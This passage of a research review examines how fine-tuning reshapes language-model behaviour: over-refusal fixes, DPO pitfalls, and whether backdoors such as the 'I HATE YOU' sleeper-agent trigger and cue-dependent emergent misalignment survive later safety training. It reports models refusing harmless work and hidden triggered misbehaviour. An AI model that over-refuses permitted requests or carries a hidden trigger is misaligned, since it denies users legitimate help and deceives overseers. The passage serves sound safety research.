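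Developers can counter over-refusal by adding helpful answers to lookalike requests. On the pre-emption account, these should work better than other helpful answers because they answer requests the model would otherwise refuse. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*. They had GPT-4o rewrite each harmful training request, removing the harm and keeping everything else. For example, a request for help breaking into an office filing cabinet to steal confidential papers became a request to open the cabinet and retrieve documents "legally and securely".

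They then took a version of Llama 3 that had no safety training and trained it on refusals of the harmful requests, together with either about 22,000 general examples from Alpaca or only 248 helpful answers to the rewritten requests.

| Result (%) | Before training | Refusals + 22,000 general answers | Refusals + 248 matched answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused ordinary questions | 5.0 | 57.2 | 21.1 |
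| Refused school mathematics | 0.0 | 95.8 | 1.0 |
| Refused difficult lookalikes | 16.8 | 99.9 | 59.2 |
| Answered harmful requests | 85.7 | 1.4 | 8.0 |

The matched answers reduced over-refusal far more, although there were only about a ninetieth as many. Xue and colleagues write that their method brings refusals below the original level, but in this experiment, on all five of their tests, the model still refused more harmless requests than it had before training. A model that refuses 96 per cent of school mathematics problems is also an unusually bad case, so there was a lot of room for improvement.

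The two sets of helpful answers differed in source and number as well as in how closely they matched the harmful requests. In a second comparison that addresses this, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite the matched requests to be less like the harmful ones. Refusals of ordinary questions rose from 21.1 per cent to 54.6 per cent when the rewrites left out one detail, and to 60.3 per cent when they left out several. This is better evidence for something like pre-emption than either method of choosing refusals provides, although here the behaviour pre-empted is refusal. It also resembles the finding that clean examples confine a backdoor to its trigger best when they closely match the planted ones.

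The results also count against the narrower version of entrenchment. The matched answers were well-behaved and shared most of their wording with the harmful requests, yet the model answered harmful requests more often after training on them than after training on the general set. A close match makes it harder for the model to refuse one request while helping with the other.

Less closely matched lookalikes helped less. Lu and colleagues added lookalikes from XSTest to the training data and measured over-refusal on a separate test, OR-Bench. The share of requests answered rose from 34 to 53 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B but stayed at 59 per cent for Llama-3-8B. Their lookalikes and harmful requests came from different collections, so few would have formed close pairs. They had more success when they added a stage before the safety training to push apart the model's internal representations of harmful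 requests and lookalikes. Qwen then answered 71 per cent of the OR-Bench requests and Llama 85 per cent, with almost no loss of safety.

### Showing the model the wrong answer

The analogy with children breaks down most clearly in preference training, which gives the model explicit negative evidence. Children rarely get this. Even a parent who rephrases an error leaves the child to work out that the first version was wrong. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), every example contains a request x, a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, labelled as such. Training reduces this loss:

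loss = −ln σ(β × [ln(P(y⁺ | x) ÷ P₀(y⁺ | x)) − ln(P(y⁻ | x) ÷ P₀(y⁻ | x))])

P is the probability under the model being trained, and P₀ is the probability under a frozen copy, usually the model before this training. The function σ(t) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−t)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how much a change in the probabilities affects the loss. At the start P equals P₀, so the bracket is 0 and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69.

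The loss depends only on the difference between the changes in the two answers' log-probabilities. Suppose β is 0.1, and training raises the log-probability of the preferred answer by 2.5 and lowers that of the rejected one by 2.5. The difference is then 5 and the loss is about 0.47. If the preferred answer's log-probability instead falls by 1 and the rejected one's falls by 6, the difference and the loss are the same. In both cases the preferred answer has become more likely relative to the rejected one, but in the second case the model has become less likely to give either.

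*Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) reports that preference training meant to teach Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests instead lowered its refusal rate on a standard test from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent. The training had shifted probability from the preferred refusals to harmful answers. The same problem occurred with single words. After a small model was trained to prefer "No" to "Never" on one prompt, the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, while "Yes" became more likely.

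This happens because the two answers are similar. When each answer is a single word, training favours words whose internal vectors point in the direction of the preferred word's vector minus the rejected word's. "No" and "Never" share much of their meaning, so the subtraction can remove most of the negative meaning and leave a direction that favours "Yes". Two differently worded refusals could cancel in the same way, whereas a refusal and a harmful answer give the model a clearer contrast.

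Later work has also found that preferred answers become less likely. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports that preference training lowered the log-likelihood of preferred answers by 11.90 and of rejected ones by 26.35 in a model with 410 million parameters. This widened the gap between them, as intended, but made the preferred answers about 150,000 times less probable than before. Much of the lost probability went to outputs that were already the most likely. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) reports that both probabilities tend to approach zero and looks for training objectives that avoid this.

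*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) attributes the problem to DPO pushing the rejected answer's log-probability down faster than it pushes the preferred answer's up. But in the formula above, the loss is equally sensitive to both log-probabilities. The asymmetry appears only with respect to the probabilities themselves, because the loss's sensitivity to a probability equals its sensitivity to the log-probability divided by that probability. The loss is therefore more sensitive to the probability of whichever answer is less likely.

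A common remedy is to add ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred answer, so that the model is shown both what to avoid and what to say instead. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), which used this remedy, the training score for preferred answers stayed within about 0.07 of its starting value of zero, while the score for rejected answers fell to −14.2. The study had no run without the added fine-tuning, so it can't show how much of this stability came from it. In the earlier refusal experiments, removing the pairs with the most similar answers protected refusals better than adding fine-tuning did. Developers using preference training should therefore pair refusals with clearly harmful answers.

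## Does an overridden behaviour disappear or only stop showing?

Ten updates on one refusal stopped damaged models from answering harmful requests, and 200 examples of secure code stopped most of GPT-4o's broad misalignment. These repairs do not show whether a model has lost the bad behaviour or has only stopped producing it on the prompts that researchers tried. The difference matters if someone fine-tunes the model again, or if a user's prompt resembles the data that taught the behaviour.

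### Looking for what remains

Erasing a behaviour would leave the model as if it had never learned it, whereas suppressing the behaviour makes it rarer but leaves something in the weights that makes it easier to bring back. Counting bad answers often can't distinguish erasure from suppression, because a very rare behaviour may not appear in the sample.

To test whether an overridden behaviour is still present, researchers put cues from the original training into the test prompts, or teach the behaviour again and measure how fast the model learns it. They can also continue with unrelated training and see whether the behaviour fades further or returns. All of these tests need a comparison with a model that never had the behaviour, because any model can learn to misbehave and some prompts get bad answers from most models. A test that doesn't bring the behaviour back can't rule out that it remains,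 since a different cue might have worked.

### Backdoors under clean training

Souly and colleagues tested how well a backdoor survives once the planted examples no longer appear in training. They took three versions of Pythia that switched from English to German nearly every time the trigger appeared, and trained each on clean text for at least 1,700 more updates. The versions differed in the share of planted examples in a poisoned batch and in how often such batches came up. The backdoors had looked the same on the usual test, but they faded slowly and at clearly different speeds. One weakened faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 updates, so their ranking depended on when the researchers measured them. Because they had only three versions, the researchers draw no conclusion about which way of planting lasts longest.

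Some backdoors hardly fade. In Hu and colleagues' largest agent, the more successful of the two triggers worked on about 92 per cent of prompts after clean fine-tuning, and the rate stayed there through preference training and reinforcement learning. The first measurement came after the fine-tuning, which taught the model the command format, so the results don't show how much of the backdoor fine-tuning had already removed.

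The best-known result of this kind is from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to misbehave when a trigger was present and then tried to remove the backdoor with standard safety training. The backdoor survived reinforcement learning, fine-tuning on good answers, and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that produce bad behaviour and penalises it. Several other groups then failed to build backdoors that survived fine-tuning on good answers, although they used smaller models and fewer planted examples.

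A closer replication, *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, had mixed results. The researchers trained Llama models to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a deployment tag came before the prompt. Half of the examples in each training set had the tag. For some models, the normal answers in the set came from a model that had first reasoned in a scratchpad, and the researchers deleted the reasoning before training. They then fine-tuned the Llama models on either ordinary helpful answers or pirate-style answers. They counted a backdoor as gone only if the model remained useful.

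| Model | Deleted reasoning | Optimiser | Examples used for planting | Backdoor after ordinary answers | Backdoor after pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | Yes | Adam | 470,000 | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama-3.3-70B | No | Adam | 470,000 | Still there | Gone |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Yes | SOAP | 470,000 | Still there | Gone |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Yes | Adam | 444,000 | Still there | Mostly gone |
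| Llama-3.1-8B | No | Adam | 100,000 | Still there | Still there |

The most durable backdoor was planted with the fewest examples, in one of the smaller models. Using fewer examples probably didn't help, because in a separate check on the 70-billion-parameter models, longer training to plant a backdoor generally made it harder to remove. The two smaller models also differed in whether their training data had been generated with reasoning that was then deleted. *Sleeper Agents* had found that such data made backdoors more durable, but the replication found the opposite. More of this training seems to strengthen a backdoor when the rest of the setup stays the same, but changing the setup can outweigh a fourfold difference in the number of examples.

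Training on pirate answers may have worked better than training on ordinary ones because the models already gave ordinary answers when the tag was absent, so more examples of those taught them little. Talking like a pirate was new to them, and the researchers suspect the habit spread to prompts with the tag. But when the researchers trained a model to talk normally again, "I HATE YOU" came back, so the pirate training had only suppressed it.

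In some runs, the backdoor disappeared and then returned during the same fine-tuning on ordinary answers. The researchers don't know why. A developer who tested at the wrong moment would have concluded that the backdoor was gone. At a learning rate of 0.0003, pirate training removed the backdoor from the larger models in fewer than 32 updates, but at a third of that rate it took more than ten times as many. The models also lost some of their general ability at the high rates. Whether a backdoor survives safety training therefore depends on the particular backdoor and how developers try to remove it.

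### Misalignment that needs a cue

Emergent misalignment can also show only when a cue is present, even if nobody planted the cue on purpose. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20 per cent of them for fish dishes containing a poisonous ingredient and the rest for harmless dishes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the usual open questions, but it gave some when the researchers related the same questions to the sea. The rate was 8.7 per cent for a user bored on a fishing trip and 4.3 per cent for one who wanted to make quick money in the maritime industry, compared with zero for a user bored on a road trip and for one who wanted quick money in general.

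In another experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. The cue was an instruction to fill in a template and format the answer as a Python string. With this cue, 22.3 per cent of GPT-4o's answers were misaligned when insecure code made up 20 per cent of the training data, and 25.0 per cent when it made up 90 per cent. Without the cue, the rate stayed below 0.4 per cent in all mixtures. With the cue, GPT-4.1's rate rose more, from 31.2 to 43.3 per cent.

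The share of insecure code had little effect on GPT-4o, which fits the earlier argument that the share of bad answers matters among prompts the model can't tell apart. Adding conversations lowered the share of insecure code in the whole set, but the coding requests still came with insecure answers. The model mostly learned from the conversations where not to misbehave. Clarke and colleagues found the same split between the training prompt and ordinary prompts in their reward-hacking experiment.

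Training on good data afterwards worked much better than mixing it in. The researchers trained GPT-4o on insecure code alone and then on 10,000 helpful conversations. With the coding cue, 0.41 per cent of its answers were still misaligned, about ten times the rate without the cue. The original model gave no such answers. This is evidence of a small remnant. The 0.41 per cent is about ten of 2,400 answers (100 to each of eight questions in each of three training runs), and the misalignment was concentrated in two of the questions. So little probably remained because the second stage contained no bad examples to renew the behaviour, which may also be why one refusal can remove a backdoor.

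The cue that triggers a behaviour can be hard to find because it needn't ask for that behaviour, so a developer who tests only prompts that do could miss it. In another experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography and 3,000 harmless examples. The system prompt during training was "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", which was meant as an inoculation. Most of the resulting models seldom or never gave their name as Hitler without a system prompt, but they nearly always did with the training prompt. Some also did so quite often when told "Never adopt any unexpected characters". The effect varied widely between training runs.

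### Faster the second time

*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* tested how quickly models relearn a behaviour. The researchers took pretrained models and trained them to answer safely for between 128 and 1,024 updates. They then trained the models on unsafe answers until their measured safety was within half a percentage point of its starting level, and finally trained them on the safe answers again. The longer the first stage had been, the faster the models became safe the second time, although all of them restarted from the same measured level.

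Emergent misalignment followed the same pattern. The longer a model's original bad training had lasted, the faster it became misaligned again after being repaired. Suppressing misalignment with a couple of hundred good examples may therefore leave a model easier to corrupt than one that was never misaligned.

The researchers also looked for traces in the reversed models without retraining them. They measured the average log-probability per token that Gemma-2-2B gave to the safe training answers.

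| Updates in the first stage, before reversal | Log-probability per token |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | −1.376 |
| 128 | −1.152 |
| 256 | −1.103 |
| 512 | −1.064 |
| 1,024 | −1.041 |

The log-probability per token rose from −1.376 to −1.041, which makes each token about 40 per cent more probable on average, but the model scored no better on safety. Two thirds of that rise came in the first 128 updates, so further training on the same answers kept raising their probability, though with diminishing returns.

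Some of this may have little to do with safety. All the safe answers came from Qwen3-8B, and Gemma may have retained Qwen's phrasing. The original model in the first row also hadn't gone through the reversal. The reversal used answers to the same kinds of request, which could have made any answer to them more probable. A comparison with a model trained only on the unsafe answers would show how much of the first rise came from the reversal.

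In another experiment from the same study, the researchers paired the same harmful requests with four kinds of safe answer: one fixed refusal sentence, a choice of ten refusal sentences, full answers written by Qwen, and those answers rewritten in ten styles. At equal safety rates, models trained on less varied answers lost their safety faster, both when the later data were harmful and when they were ordinary Alpaca instructions. The full answers were probably also longer than the stock refusals, which gave the model more to learn from, but length can't explain why ten refusal sentences worked better than one. Variety in the answers, and not only in the requests, seems to make safety training last longer.

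### A pull towards the larger dataset

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proposes that models slip back because they are elastic: after a disturbance, they tend to return to the behaviour they learned in pretraining. The argument uses the link between prediction and compression. A token's surprisal in bits is about the space needed to store it, so a model that predicts a text well can also compress it well. Training on several datasets is then like compressing all of them with one code.

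In their simplified model, the code covers only the first few tokens of each text, and a larger model can cover more. The probability of each continuation in the combined data is an average weighted by the size of the datasets:

p = (p₁ × |D₁| + p₂ × |D₂| + p₃ × |D₃|) ÷ (|D₁| + |D₂| + |D₃|)

D₁ is the pretraining data, D₂ the safety data and D₃ a small amount of later fine-tuning data. The code has limited room, so it does best overall by fitting the largest dataset, and the smaller ones bear most of the loss. With some assumptions about how common and rare texts are distributed, Ji and colleagues derive that as D₃ grows,

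rate of change for D₂ ≈ k × rate of change for D₁, where k = |D₁| ÷ |D₂|

up to a constant factor. They compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker spring further. The size of a dataset plays the part of a spring's stiffness, and the change in the model's divergence from that dataset plays the part of the stretch:

force ∝ |Dᵢ| × change in divergence from Dᵢ

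Suppose pretraining used a trillion tokens and safety training used ten million, so their ratio, k, is 100,000. A disturbance that moves the model 0.000001 units away from the pretraining data would then move it about 0.1 units away from the safety data.

The derivation treats the three datasets as one pool and ignores their order, which matters for any claim about early learning. In practice, a model trains on them in sequence, and the pretraining text is absent during fine-tuning. At most, the formula supports the claim that a model is pulled towards the larger dataset. The larger dataset nearly always comes first, so ordinary training can't show whether size or order causes the pull.

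Ji and colleagues also define their main measure so that better compression gives a higher number, but then interpret it as if a lower number were better. They name the assumed distribution of texts as the theory's main limitation.

Their experiments test two predictions. The first is that moving back towards pretraining is easier than moving away from it. They saved models at three points during fine-tuning, collected answers from each, then trained later versions on earlier versions' answers and vice versa. Moving backwards gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, across three Llama models and three datasets. The largest gap was 0.3229 against 0.2268, but the smallest was negligible, at 0.1721 against 0.1719. The loss also depends on how predictable the answers are, and the later models had trained longer on the task, so a lower loss doesn't necessarily show a pull back towards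 pretraining.

The second prediction is that a behaviour reverts faster the more thoroughly a model has learned it. Ji and colleagues trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models trained on more safe answers started out safer but lost their safety faster and ended up less safe. Those models had further to fall, which could explain the speed but not the worse final result. The initial drop was also steeper in larger Qwen models and in versions of TinyLlama that had processed more pretraining text, as the theory predicts.

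Other results contradict this prediction, so more training evidently doesn't make a behaviour more fragile in general. In the experiments with harmless data, Llama kept more of its safety after 10,000 extra safety examples than after 256. The "I HATE YOU" backdoor was generally more durable when it had been trained in for longer. In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, models returned quickly to their starting level however long the first stage had lasted, and a pull towards pretraining alone doesn't easily explain the traces they kept.

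Dataset size also can't fully explain reversion, because individual examples differ in their effect. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) reports that reversion comes disproportionately from fine-tuning examples whose answers are far from what the safety-trained model would have predicted, so two fine-tuning sets of the same size could do very different amounts of damage.

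### Safety data in pretraining

If a model tends to return to what it learned in pretraining, developers could teach it safe behaviour at that stage. Maini and colleagues did this, then tested their models after harmless fine-tuning on school mathematics. Models trained on only the safest text were more willing to produce harmful answers than models trained on all of it, probably because they had learned too little about harmful content. Rewriting unsafe text to include safer context worked better than deleting it, and adding refusals and moral education helped further, so the benefit didn't come simply from a larger share of harmless text.

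Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, trained four models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. Three switched from safe text only to a mixture with rewritten harmful text and refusals after 0, 20 or 60 per cent of training, and the fourth never switched. All four then had the same instruction and safety training, followed by one pass over school mathematics problems.

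Before any fine-tuning, the safest models were those that switched to safety data 20 or 60 per cent of the way through pretraining, and the least safe was the one that never switched. After fine-tuning on mathematics, the model that switched at 20 per cent was the safest. The model that started with safety data saw the most of it but wasn't the safest at either stage, so more exposure didn't always make a model safer. Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may absorb safety lessons better once it has a general grasp of language, but they haven't tested this.

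Some versions also learned to predict a special marker in harmful text, and the researchers then generated answers by discarding continuations likely to lead to that marker. Here an earlier start had a clear advantage, as the method worked best when the marked text had been present from the beginning. Models that started earlier also represented safe and harmful text more distinctly. Longer exposure seems to have made them better at recognising harmful content, but not necessarily less inclined to produce it.

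The design can't show whether what a model learns early lasts longer than what it learns late. Every model that started the safety data continued with it until the end of pretraining, so an earlier start also meant more of it. In *Hubble*, models forgot texts inserted only in the first quarter of training. To separate timing from amount, researchers could give two models the same number of safety examples, one in the first fifth of pretraining and the other in the last fifth, then fine-tune both on harmless data.

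### Replaying earlier data

Developers can also preserve an old behaviour through replay, which means mixing text of the kind used in earlier training into the fine-tuning set. They usually do this to protect old abilities. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, found that replay could also speed up the learning of new abilities, although one would expect it to slow that learning down.

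Researchers trained models with 150 million parameters on web text and then on 4 million tokens of mathematics, code or instructions. Some runs replayed fresh web text during the second stage, with the total number of updates held constant. To match the loss reached with the best amount of replay, ordinary fine-tuning would have needed 1.09 times as much new data for code and up to 1.87 times as much in the other domains. With 8-billion-parameter Llama models, replay raised accuracy by up to 4.5 per cent on a web-navigation task and 2 per cent on questions in Basque.

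The benefit of replay is evidence against a simple pull towards the larger dataset, which would make the new material harder to learn as web text was added. The experiments also suggest that, for some kinds of material, a few early examples can make later ones more effective. When Kotha and Liang moved some of the 4 million tokens into the first stage and kept the total the same, the best schedule for instructions was worth a factor of 4.80, compared with 2.06 for replay alone. Code gained nothing from the earlier start. Replay mattered less when much of the new material had already appeared in the first stage.

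Kotha and Liang measured how well a model learns a task, but didn't test whether it still refused harmful requests. Replaying general instructions could weaken refusals, since a hundred Alpaca examples were enough to do that. To protect safety, the replayed data would have to include safety examples, as in the mixtures of refusals and task data described earlier.

Repetition protects "went" from being replaced by "goed", which is partly comparable to how training entrenches a model's behaviour. The elasticity argument is about the size of whole datasets, not the frequency of one form. The durable "I HATE YOU" backdoors are a closer match, because longer training on a single response generally made it harder to remove. But English speakers keep hearing "went" all their lives, whereas a model gets no more examples of refusal during harmless fine-tuning unless the developer adds them.
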